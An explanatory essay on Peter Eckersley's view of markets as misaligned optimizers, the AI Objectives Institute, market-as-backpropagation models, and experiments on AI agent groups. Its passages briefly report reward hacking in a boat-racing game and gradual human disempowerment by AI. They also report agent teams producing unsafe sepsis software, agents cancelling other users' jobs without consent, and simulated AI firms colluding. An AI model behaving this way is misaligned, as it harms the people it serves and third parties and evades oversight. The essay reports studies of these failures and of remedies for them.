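# Peter Eckersley's view of markets and institutions as misaligned optimizers

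## Eckersley's premise and the institute he founded on it

Peter Eckersley was a computer scientist who, around 2021, co-founded the AI Objectives Institute (AOI), a non-profit research group. Its founding premise was that markets and institutions go wrong in much the same way as badly specified AI systems. Each pursues a measurable target that only roughly matches what people want, and harm arises where the two differ. Eckersley thought that lessons about correcting one kind of system could help correct the other.

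Suppose, for example, that a filter on a factory's chimney would cost the owners $30,000 a year and spare the neighbours $200,000 a year in illness and dirt. With the filter, the owners and neighbours together would be $170,000 a year better off. But the owners would be $30,000 worse off, because nobody pays them for clean air. Since they are trying to increase their profit, they leave the filter out, even if they wish the neighbours no harm.

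AI researchers would call the firm an optimizer, meaning a system that pushes the world towards higher values of some measure. That measure is its objective function, which for the firm is profit. Profit is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. It is often a decent one, since a profitable bakery usually bakes bread that people like. But the neighbours' illness is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. Economists call the outcome a market failure because voluntary trade leaves people worse off than they could be.

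The obvious fix is to add the missing term. If the government taxes a year of unfiltered smoke at $200,000, the filter pays for itself many times over. But the tax collector has to measure the smoke, and the measurement is a proxy too. If inspectors read a meter on the chimney, the owners may find it cheaper to vent the smoke through a side door. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. An intervention that does harm, by accident or on purpose, is a regulatory failure.

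AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, runs into the same trouble. Designers have to give a system some measure to increase, and a capable system may increase it in ways they never had in mind. The Brookings working paper *Aligned with whom* distinguishes direct alignment, which concerns whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups. The factory is directly aligned because it does what its owners want, but its pollution makes it socially misaligned. An AI system that ran the factory as the owners wanted would pollute just as much. Anyone who calls both a market and an AI system "misaligned" therefore has to say whom each is misaligned with, since the answer may differ.

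Eckersley came to this work from digital privacy and AI policy. *About Peter Eckersley* lists a doctorate in computer science and law, many years as Chief Computer Scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group), and a term as the first Director of Research at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits. He was also a visiting fellow at OpenAI and a co-founder of Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections. His technical work included SafeLife, a test environment for the safety of systems that learn by trial and error, and a study of why powerful optimizers might need uncertainty in their ethical objectives. On the same page, he describes AOI as an organization for work on AI and "transformations of capitalism", which could be read in more than one way.

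### The comparison before Eckersley

In December 2017, two science-fiction writers likened companies to runaway AI. Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* began with Elon Musk's scenario of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and turns the Earth's whole surface into strawberry fields. Chiang answered that corporations are machines with the same lack of insight, and that they already surround us. The people who run them can presumably step back and ask whether their current course is a good idea, but capitalism does not reward them for doing so.

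Chiang thought that the technologists' fears about AI were sincere but reflected Silicon Valley's own habits, not a real threat. He also found it ironic that people were proposing to align future AI with human goals in a society that had done nothing to align Facebook or Amazon with the public good, a point closer to Eckersley's concern. He wanted companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, but said explicitly that they need not abandon it.

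Charles Stross (2017), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, a keynote to a hacker congress in Leipzig, called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". A firm may exist to make cars, brew beer or sell insurance, but if it brings in no money, it goes bust or a bigger firm buys it. So every firm comes to seek revenue, whatever else it is for. AI researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which systems with different final goals end up sharing the same intermediate ones. Stross added that real companies, unlike the caricature of a single-minded machine, have several agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge.

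Stross also credited regulation with making cars far safer than they were in the 1930s, among other things, and then described how it fails. He argued that industries capture their regulators because the people who understand a complex technology mostly work in it. Law also lags behind technology. The European Union's rule on cookie notices arrived in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track their visitors. The writer who covered the talk for Boing Boing (2017) said he held the same view of corporations, so the idea was in fairly wide circulation by the end of that year.

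Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Chiang the next month in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted the likeness and extended it, saying that evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money, and politics for electability. In his example, Facebook "knows" that people enjoy offline friendships, because the people in it know this, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. He rejected Chiang's inference that AI is not a danger, arguing that fusion plants resemble stars, yet nobody concludes from this that fusion plants will never exist. He also warned that the comparison fails if taken too far. Some of his readers protested that Chiang had only used AI as a way of looking at capitalism. That describes most of the essay fairly, but Chiang also dismissed the danger from AI, and a resemblance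 to corporations is no reason to do that.

Eckersley treated the likeness between markets and AI systems as a research lead. If both fail through the same mechanism, a remedy for one may also work for the other. Others had already made the comparison, described the broad class of optimizers, and complained that regulation fails. But using the comparison this way only makes sense for someone who takes both problems seriously, and Chiang did not.

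Eckersley also explained failed regulation differently from Stross. Stross attributed it to capture, because regulators mostly come from the industry they are supposed to control, and to lag, because technology changes faster than law. Eckersley's explanation was Goodhart's law, which applies even to an honest and prompt regulator, because the regulator still has to write the rule in terms of something measurable.

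Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues for decoupling the social and technological aspects of AI to design reforms. Its proposals include making companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI development, taxing and redistributing profits, and enforcing antitrust law strongly. Making a company pay for its environmental costs is the standard way to price an externality, and is consistent with Eckersley's premise. But the post treats these reforms as answers to problems with capitalism that AI makes worse, and not as specific to the technology. Eckersley expected people who study AI to have something to contribute to the reforms themselves.

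### The exchange with Zvi Mowshowitz

In December 2021 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about a grant round in which he had helped assess applicants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund for work on humanity's long-term prospects. He judged AOI harmful and would not link to its website. When a reader asked why, he replied that the institute meant to bring AI "under democratic control" and then use it to enforce a political agenda. He thought nobody should do this with any agenda, because it turns AI into a fight over who controls it. He also strongly opposed the agenda he believed AOI had.

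Eckersley set out the premise in a reply in the comments. He began by conceding that AOI's first public communications had probably put too much weight on one part of its thinking, the claim that one can view some of the harm markets do as "missing components of the objective function". These are things left out of the measure that a market optimizes, such as clean air in the factory's case. He limited the claim to "some types" of outcome and added that an outcome may be bad only according to some people's preferences.

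He then said that the corollary "absolutely isn't that we should dismantle markets or capitalism". He wanted an algorithmic approach to whether and how to add the missing incentives. The word "whether" leaves open the possibility that doing nothing is the best response to a particular market failure.

Eckersley thought that AOI had said too little about the reason for such caution, which was that anyone who intervenes in a market runs a significant risk of bad, unintended consequences "via Goodhart's law and other processes". He applied this to taxes, subsidies and regulation, and equally to private schemes such as product labels and ESG objectives (environmental, social and governance targets that companies and investors adopt). He called these failures "deeply analogous to AI safety failures". On this view, regulators are like AI designers because they set a target for a system they do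 not fully control, and the system may meet that target without producing the result they wanted.

Eckersley then suggested that people on the left and the right disagree partly because they hold different Bayesian priors, meaning different estimates of how likely something is before they look at the particular case. Some think that when things go wrong, the usual cause is a market optimizing for the wrong outcome, while others think it is bureaucratic interference. If he was right, part of the disagreement is about how often each happens, and evidence could in principle narrow it. However, he gave no evidence for this explanation, and people may also disagree about which harms count and who should bear them, which counting failures would not settle.

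He ended by saying that both kinds of failure very likely occur at some rate, and that AOI's goal was to reduce both rates. Few would dispute that both occur, but his reply did not address the harder questions of how often each occurs and what would reduce one without increasing the other. Another participant asked how AOI's approach compared with the large economic literature on market and government failure, and objected that a market has no objective function for anyone to edit.

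The reply partly met the charge as it applied to the content of the agenda. Eckersley disclaimed what he called object-level politics, meaning positions on which goals society should pursue, and he gave regulatory failure as much prominence as market failure, which a partisan of state control would be unlikely to do. But he also allowed that AOI might take positions on how economic goals should be chosen. That is a political question too, since the choice of procedure affects which goals win. Someone also has to decide that clean air is a missing component while, say, the survival of small shops is not, and an algorithm can't make that decision until people have specified what to value.

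Eckersley barely answered Mowshowitz's other objection, that nobody should use AI to impose a social programme, however good. He wrote about adding incentives to markets but didn't say what part AI would play. Mowshowitz agreed to talk and allowed that communication might have fallen short, but he did not withdraw his criticism, saying that if AOI really had no political agenda, its public material was highly misleading. Another commenter offered a milder explanation, that readers who see a phrase like "capitalism is suboptimal" tend to suspect a more radical programme behind it, and that the vocabulary of academic economics would have alarmed fewer of them. That seems plausible, since AOI's co-founder summed up its work as "transformations of capitalism".

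### The institute after 2021

AOI received $485,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eckersley died in September 2022, within a year of the exchange. In March 2023, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed a *Wired* report that the AI entrepreneur Deger Turan had signed on to lead the institute (IAPP, 2023). According to the notice, AOI existed to keep AI from serving "single-minded, destructive forces", with nationalism, unequal incomes and climate change as the examples. These examples come from press coverage after Eckersley's death and are no evidence of what he intended, though they sound more political than anything in his reply.

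The AI Objectives Institute (AOI) published its whitepaper, *A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization*, in February 2023. In a later post introducing its research, AOI restated the premise in a weaker form, saying that solutions to problems in technical systems "may generalize to the dynamics of social systems, or vice versa". The post is instead organized around differential technological development, which means choosing which technologies to develop sooner so that protective and beneficial ones stay ahead of dangerous ones. AOI sorted its work into three avenues: the governability of institutions and AI systems, cooperation at large scale, and human autonomy. It also ruled out research on technical alignment except where it touched the integration of AI with social systems. The half of Eckersley's exchange in which experience with markets helps engineers build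 safer AI was therefore a smaller part of the programme than the premise would suggest.

Turan was still at AOI when he signed *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which Curtis, Iyer and colleagues set out with people from universities and other non-profits. Colleen McKenzie, another signatory from AOI, has served as the institute's executive director. The donation platform Every.org dates the institute's nonprofit status to 2024 in its entry *Ai Objectives Institute*.

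AOI has changed its description of itself more than once. A version from around 2024, preserved in P2P Foundation's *AI Objectives Institute*, describes it as a lab "building AI tools for coordination and deliberation" and doesn't mention markets or capitalism. That fits the projects of the period, such as Talk to the City, a tool for analysing public consultations. AOI's newsletter, which Reletter's *AOI’s Newsletter* lists with issues up to February 2026, has a blurb about giving both AI and economic systems "genuine human objectives".

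By March 2026 the AI Objectives Institute described itself on its home page as a lab for "decoding and realigning the incentives that determine AI futures". It named AI, markets and bureaucracies as large-scale systems to harness for humanity's interests, and it was advertising for economists. This is closer to Eckersley's reply than the 2024 wording, because it includes both markets and bureaucracies, whose failures he wanted to reduce. The page also listed "free markets" among the means of serving humanity's interests, whereas Eckersley had written on his own homepage about transforming capitalism.

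Reviewers of AI safety research still classify AOI under the original idea. *Aligning what?*, an entry in one such review, places it among researchers who want to align cultures, markets and AI-assisted institutions as well as individual AI systems. The entry estimates that all the groups taking this approach add up to the equivalent of five to ten full-time people.

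## Formal models of markets as optimizers

The commenter who told Eckersley that a market has no objective function was contrasting markets with AI systems. Engineers who dislike what an AI system optimizes for can find the objective in its code and change it. A market has no objective in its "source code", the commenter wrote, because it is just a group of people who pursue their own interests through voluntary trades. On this view, markets go wrong because each person's best move depends on what the others do, which can leave everyone worse off than they needed to be, and not because a designer chose a bad goal.

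In the factory example, if a thousand neighbours each lose $200 a year to the smoke, they could buy the $30,000 filter for $30 each and come out $170 ahead. But a neighbour who refuses to pay breathes the same clean air, so each has a reason to let the others pay, and they may never buy the filter. This explanation doesn't use an objective function. If the problem is that the neighbours can't rely on one another, a residents' association with compulsory dues might work as well as the tax on smoke.

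Still, a system can raise some measure without containing any statement of it. Evolution favours organisms that leave more descendants, though no gene encodes this as an aim. The commenter is right that nobody can edit a market's objective directly, but the market may still have one. The test is whether trading reliably raises some measure, and under what conditions.

### Prices as derivatives

*A market is a neural network* (2022), an essay on a discussion forum, gives the intuitive case. A neural network is a web of simple units, each of which combines its inputs according to adjustable weights. To train it, a program uses backpropagation, which starts at the output and works backwards to calculate how a small change in each unit would affect the result. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in whichever direction improves the result. A market is a web of firms, with raw materials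 at one end and consumers at the other. If consumers spend more on phones, phone makers buy more chips and chip makers buy more silicon, so the change in demand travels backwards through the web as money.

The essay's author called the analogy between markets and neural networks sketchy and listed what it left out, including externalities and the question of whether satisfying consumers amounts to maximizing any well-defined function. The author thought a good enough economist or computer scientist could probably make the analogy rigorous, so that a proof about neural networks would also apply to markets. One reader rejected the analogy altogether, arguing that neural networks are powerful because they learn from examples to handle inputs they have never seen, and that backpropagation is only one stage of that process. The author replied that markets also adapt to new conditions, but granted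 that what they optimize for keeps changing, whereas a network approximates a fixed function.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had already worked out a simple case. Wentworth (2018), in *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*, imagined three firms in a row. One turns natural gas into ethylene, the next turns ethylene into plastic, and the last moulds the plastic into food containers. Suppose that a firm turns q units of its input into f(q) units of output. Its profit is

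p_out × f(q) − p_in × q

where p_out and p_in are the prices of a unit of output and of input. If the firm is too small to affect either price, its profit is highest where

p_in = p_out × f′(q)

Here f′(q) is the extra output from one more unit of input. So the price of plastic is the price of containers times the number of containers that one more unit of plastic yields. The price of ethylene follows from the price of plastic in the same way, and so on up the chain. Backpropagation multiplies the same derivatives in the same order.

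The price of each good in this calculation is its shadow price, the amount by which total welfare would rise with one more unit of it. A single chain matches a neural network exactly, with each firm corresponding to a layer and each good to a unit in that layer. If every firm adjusts its methods to raise its profit at the going prices, the firms make the same adjustments that training would. The recursion also works when a good has several possible buyers. Suppliers then shift their output towards the buyers who value the next unit most, until all the buyers they still serve value it equally. At AOI, Aanjaneya Kumar and Anders Sandberg had informally noticed the analogy between economies and learning algorithms.

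In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) designed learning systems that work as markets, the reverse of modeling markets as optimizers. In the simplest design, small programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays the previous holder, acts, collects any reward and then sells the right to the next winner, so programs that leave things in a valuable state make money. A more elaborate version splits the world into separate goods. Once it is settled who buys from whom, prices come from passing consumers' bids backwards through the network. These artificial markets do have source code, including a line that adds the reward, so the commenter's objection doesn't apply to them. But Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assumed a method for finding equilibrium prices, and noted that computing such prices is often intractable.

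The mathematics also takes as given consumers' utilities, meaning how much they value each bundle of goods. It is simplest when the network has no loops, though real economies have many (steel mills use machines made of steel). The equations describe what one more unit of each good is worth, not how anyone will respond, so the theorist has to assume an adjustment process. Wentworth wrote that firms away from equilibrium use local information to move in a generally "downhill" direction, which is looser than backpropagation.

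### A worked example

Suppose an input x costs 1 per unit. Firm A turns it into an intermediate good y, with y = 2x. Firm B turns y into a final good z, with z = √y. Consumers will pay 6 for each unit of z. A and B each stand for many small competing firms.

At x = 8, the firms make 16 units of y and 4 of z. The prices can be found by working back from consumers, to whom a unit of z is worth 6. One more unit of y yields 1/(2√16), or 0.125, more units of z, so y is worth 0.75. One more unit of x yields two units of y, so x is worth 1.5. Since x costs only 1, firms can profit by expanding. As output grows, each further unit of y adds less z, and the value of x falls until it reaches 1 at x = 18. Consumers then get 6 units of z, worth 36 to them, from inputs that cost 18. This is the output at which value exceeds cost by the most. In this sense the market optimizes, although nobody has written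 down the measure it maximizes.

Now suppose that each unit of y does 0.5 of damage to people who neither buy nor sell it. This damage is Eckersley's missing component of the objective function. The prices above don't change, so the firms still go to x = 18, where the damage is 18, which cancels the whole gain and leaves welfare at 0. Welfare is highest at x = 4.5, where it is 9. Even at x = 8, market prices lead the firms to increase x when they should reduce it. With the damage included, the true shadow price of y at that point is 0.25, so x is worth only 0.5.

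A tax of 0.5 per unit of y supplies the missing term, and the firms stop at the best point. But suppose Firm A can hide half of y from the tax collector at no cost. It then pays an average of only 0.25 per unit, and output settles at x = 8. This step is the failed intervention, because the tax applies only to measured y, while all of y causes damage.

| Case | x | y | z | Value to consumers | Cost of input | Damage | Welfare |
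|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 18 | 36 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Tax of 0.5 on all of y | 4.5 | 9 | 3 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Same tax, half of y unmeasured | 8 | 16 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The failure is mild because welfare under the leaky tax is still 8 out of a possible 9. An intervention can do much worse if the regulator has misread the strategic situation. Suppose a single company controls the supply of y and knows that selling more will lower its price. With no tax, it holds output to y = 9, which happens to maximize welfare. The same tax of 0.5 would make it cut output to y = 2.25, and welfare would fall from 9 to 6.75, even though the technology, the consumers and the unpriced damage are the same as before. So the commenter had a practical point, because knowing which term is missing isn't enough to choose a remedy when its effect also depends on the strategic situation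 in the market.

### Whether a market of many people has one objective

The example is easy partly because everyone in it values things in money. When people want different things, it is less clear that a market maximizes any one measure. Wentworth had hoped to model financial markets as maximizing expected utility, the average of a single score over the possible outcomes. This would make them much simpler to reason about, he explained in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview. But he found that even ideal markets, from which no outsider can extract free money, do not behave this way. Their preferences are path-dependent: whether a trade goes through depends on how the market reached its present state.

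Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, disputed what follows from this and wrote up his argument with Wentworth as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth told him that it didn't misrepresent his views in any important way. In the dialogue, Alice cares more about peppers and Bob cares more about mushrooms, and whether they accept an outsider's offer depends on which of them owns the goods. Because of an error in a derivative, the printed numbers leave Alice and Bob still wanting to trade with each other at what should be an equilibrium, but the point holds when the error is corrected. With the dialogue's utility functions and a price of three peppers per mushroom, Alice wants to hold six peppers per mushroom and Bob wants to hold one and a half. Suppose an outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms.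 If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he refuses. The market price is the same in both cases, so knowing it isn't enough to predict what the market will do.

Soares accepted this but said it applied to the wrong outcomes, since a market could still have consistent preferences over who gets what, not just over totals. Wentworth then gave a harder case. One offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would be where he started, so she could give him one and both would be better off. A market that refuses both offers can't be drained of resources, but it passes up a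 guaranteed gain, which a utility maximizer would never do.

Soares replied that sufficiently capable people would not pass up the gain. They would accept both offers and make side payments to each other, if they could agree on what was fair. Wentworth accepted much of this, but pointed out that the organs of a body make no side deals and that real traders coordinate poorly. Soares agreed that many existing systems are even worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding being drained.

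Wentworth later wrote, with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), that Soares had convinced him he was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell imagined two friends who share a pizza, each with a veto over any change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one blocks any move from mushroom to anchovy and the other blocks any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck on mushroom. They would do better to sign a contract in advance under which each gives up a veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy exactly as often as before, and some of their mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. Enough such contracts turn a group of utility maximizers into a single one.

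Wentworth and Lorell offered this as a sketch and listed its weak spots, such as its assumptions that the friends agree about which offers are likely to come and that the bargaining doesn't break down. Wentworth and Lorell also used the result to challenge economists, most of whom say that no single utility function describes a real market. If that is true, someone should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts.

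The factory's neighbours are missing a contract to share the cost of the filter because it is hard to sign up a thousand people and hold them to an agreement. How closely a market resembles a single optimizer therefore seems to depend on how easily people can make binding deals. Even a market with every contract in place would not necessarily optimize for human welfare, because its objective would be the result of bargaining, and people with nothing to offer would have little influence on it.

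### Who supplies the objective

In the worked example, the objective depends on a single number, the 6 that consumers will pay for z. If they lost half their income and could pay only 3, the untaxed market would produce 3 units of z instead of 6, even if they wanted z just as much.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could do something like this to whole societies. Co-author Deger Turan gave AOI as an affiliation. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for social systems as well as AI systems, and hold that economies, states and cultures are at present fairly well aligned with what people want. People maintain this partly deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. It also depends, less visibly, on these systems needing human labour and thought to run. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and wages have taken around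 60% for over a century. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work.

If AI systems do that work, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay comfortable, through shares or a basic income, while a growing part of the economy serves ends other than theirs. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become hard to afford. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without AI systems coordinating to seize power, and that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

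Lost wages would not necessarily lead to lost human control. If people own the AI companies, the profits are still human income, and the economy would serve a smaller, richer group of people. For humans as a whole to lose control, AI systems would have to direct the spending themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI labour would be too fast and complex for people to oversee, and because some AI systems may in effect own themselves. They don't estimate how likely this is.

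In either case, a tax like the one on y would not help, because nothing is missing from the prices. They reflect what buyers will pay, and ordinary people have become a smaller share of the buyers. Redistribution would address that more directly, but it requires state action, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states that depend on taxes from AI profits to have little incentive to represent their citizens.

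## Arguments and experiments on whether lessons transfer

Eckersley's premise is that knowledge of markets and institutions can help people align AI, and that methods for aligning AI can help people repair markets and institutions. Either claim could be true without the other. LaCroix and Bengio drew the same distinction in *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), a draft that predates AOI. They took the first claim as widely accepted and set out to argue for the second.

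### The black-box objection

When AOI launched, someone asked on a discussion forum how much alignment researchers could learn from its approach. One respondent doubted they could learn much, because anyone who intervenes in capitalism has to treat people as black boxes and design around whatever they might do. Engineers, by contrast, can look inside an AI system and try to work out what algorithm it implements. They can also test copies of it in identical situations, for example to check whether it uses a concept consistently. Nobody can do this with a person, who would remember the first trial. The respondent argued that researchers who used only methods that work on markets would therefore give up some of their best tools. The respondent thought it more plausible that AI alignment could improve capitalism, but said they knew much less about that.

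This is a good objection to using only economic tools. But Eckersley claimed only that lessons from one field could help in the other, and an engineer can both design incentives and inspect the system. Inspection also has limits. Hadfield and Koh (2025) call the workings of neural networks "still largely mysterious" in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists. A company whose AI system bargains with a competitor's system also can't normally look inside the competitor's.

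The objection seems more of a problem for the direction the respondent preferred. If an alignment method depends on opening up a system or copying it, nobody can use it on a company's staff. Only methods that work from the outside, such as better rewards or spot checks, have much chance of transferring.

Copying also affects which human institutions work for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, often with software tools. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that people cooperate partly to protect their reputations, whereas an operator can replace an agent that has a bad one. A second opinion may also be less useful, because two agents built on the same model can share the same errors. Törnberg therefore wants researchers to put matched populations of agents under different rules and compare the results. Economists can rarely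 do this with people, so copying makes borrowed institutions much easier to test, though less reliable.

### Incomplete contracts and incomplete rewards

Ideally, an employer's contract would set a worker's pay for every action in every possible situation. Economists call this a complete contingent contract and have long recognized that it is usually impossible to write. People can't foresee every situation, drafting is expensive, and courts can't enforce terms about things they can't observe. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that AI designers face the same limits when they write a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should expect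 their rewards to be wrong and plan accordingly.

One lesson they draw is about jobs that can be only partly measured. A school can easily measure test scores but not creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than a bonus for scores. Suppose a teacher divides 10 hours between test practice, t, and creative work, c, and her pupils' benefit is √t + √c. If she divides the time equally, the benefit is about 4.5. If a bonus leads her to spend all of it on test practice, scores rise but the benefit falls to about 3.2.

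The fixed salary works because the teacher cares about her pupils anyway. An AI system may have no such concern, so removing the reward for scores could leave it with no reason to teach at all. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield adapt the lesson for self-driving cars, suggesting that designers may need to limit the reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for considerate driving has some effect. They also acknowledge that workers have their own interests, while an AI system in principle has the goal its designer gave it. But once the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, the system and the designer are in conflict, and the economics of conflicting interests becomes relevant.

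Another of their suggestions comes from the economics of ownership. If nobody can specify a manager's job, the owner can sell the manager the firm, so that the manager gains or loses from everything that affects its value. Similarly, a social network could reward its photo-tagging AI system for the whole network's success, including revenue and public reputation, rather than just for accurate tagging. This would mostly improve what *Aligned with whom* calls direct alignment, since a firm's success may not reflect its neighbours' losses.

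*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* mainly argues that law and custom add terms that human contracts leave out. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't cover vases. A human mover with the same contract walks around the vase because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need similar outside support. In their view, the system would have to work out what the people around it would consider wrong rather than follow a fixed list of norms from its designers, since a broken vase might not matter if the boxes held urgent medical equipment.

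Current language models have learned a lot about what people consider wrong, such as breaking a vase, so ignorance of this kind is less of a problem than it was in 2018. But groups of AI agents can recognize a danger and still fail to prevent it.

### Experiments on groups of AI agents

Three studies from 2026 test arrangements familiar from human organizations and markets on AI agents, though they were not designed to test Eckersley's premise. Two do not list AOI in their references, and the third credits its central idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the computer scientist Eric Baum.

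Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would bring the average to $1,445. The experiment measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

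Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent doing the whole job with a manager dividing it among eight coders, all running on the same model. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five of Anthropic's Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, 5 for another and 1 for the last.

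Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less about an emergency when others are present. They had an AI model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Then they calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after accounting for those three behaviours.

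| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team (points) | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system, with authority to change anyone's files. Having one helped mostly because it got someone to test the software and fix it. The safety document, in which the manager set out requirements for the whole system, seems to have helped by making the coders more cautious. Only the two together worked reliably across models. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work.

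The evidence for the explanation, diffusion of responsibility, is weaker than the evidence for the remedy, assigning safety leads. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the leads, but they didn't control which teams tested their software, and the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smaller and diffusion of responsibility accounted for it less clearly. Still, the results are good evidence for Eckersley's first claim, because an idea from the study of human groups suggested a cause, and a remedy that any company could adopt worked without anyone looking inside the models.

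Those agents shared an employer and a goal, so they resembled a firm more than a market. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve. They built 77 scenarios in which users compete for something scarce, and compared separate agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for separate agents that could talk to each other and 7% for those that couldn't. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

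Larger groups did worse partly because a smaller share of their agents ever acted. With Sonnet 5, that share fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Some other models acted too freely, often cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without asking. Those runs usually scored higher, but the score counted total value and ignored whether anyone had consented.

A leader helped here too. Groups of four or eight did better than the coordinator when an extra agent directed them, with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first. But a leader didn't help when agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip. In those tasks, an agent often completed the purchase before reading a message about what another user wanted. When a leader controlled checkout, 47% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, barely more than the 46% that succeeded when Paliskara and colleagues ran them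 again unchanged. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. As with the tax on a monopolist, the right remedy depended on the cause of the failure.

These results don't show that central planning works better than markets. The agents sharing a computing budget had no prices and couldn't pay one another to give way, so the experiment resembles a common pasture more than a market. The coordinator also received every user's request directly, whereas a real planner has to ask people what they want, and they may exaggerate.

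Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, did give their agents prices. Each agent has one instruction about when to bid for the right to act and another about what to do if it wins. Each winner pays its bid to the previous winner, as in Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's simplest design. Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5 and a checker bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the house and receives 5 from the executor, the executor receives 8 from the checker, and the checker receives the 10. All three profit, though only the checker receives the reward directly. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 8. The system removes bankrupt agents, replaces them with amended versions, and makes altered copies of rich ones.

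Credit passes backwards along the chain, as in the models in which markets work like backpropagation. But an agent's bid never changes after it joins, so prices change only when agents join or leave. In *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from the Kempner Institute at Harvard, John (2026) reports that the groups had 10 to 17 members and that the researchers didn't intend to replicate a real economy.

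On a set of mathematics problems, the agents' accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% of a single agent without their restrictions. The result on financial research was more convincing, with an average of 52.5% against 45.0% for a single agent. Removing the auctions lowered that average to 48.0%, while no longer replacing failed agents with amended versions lowered it to 26.0%. Much of the benefit therefore came from replacing bad agents, and less from the bidding. Qi and colleagues have not yet compared the approach with a single model given the same amount of computing. Their economy also has no third parties whom trades could harm, so it tests whether prices can coordinate AI agents but does not test market failure.

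Collusion is a market failure that AI agents do produce. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that agents which behave well individually can drift into it, and that designers should respond with monitoring, rewards and sanctions. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), tested this in a simulated market where AI agents decided how much to produce. The agents colluded less under enforced rules than with no rules or with a prohibition written into their instructions. An economist would expect the same of human firms. But a simulated regulator can presumably see everything the firms produce, while real firms can hide things, as Firm A hid half of y.

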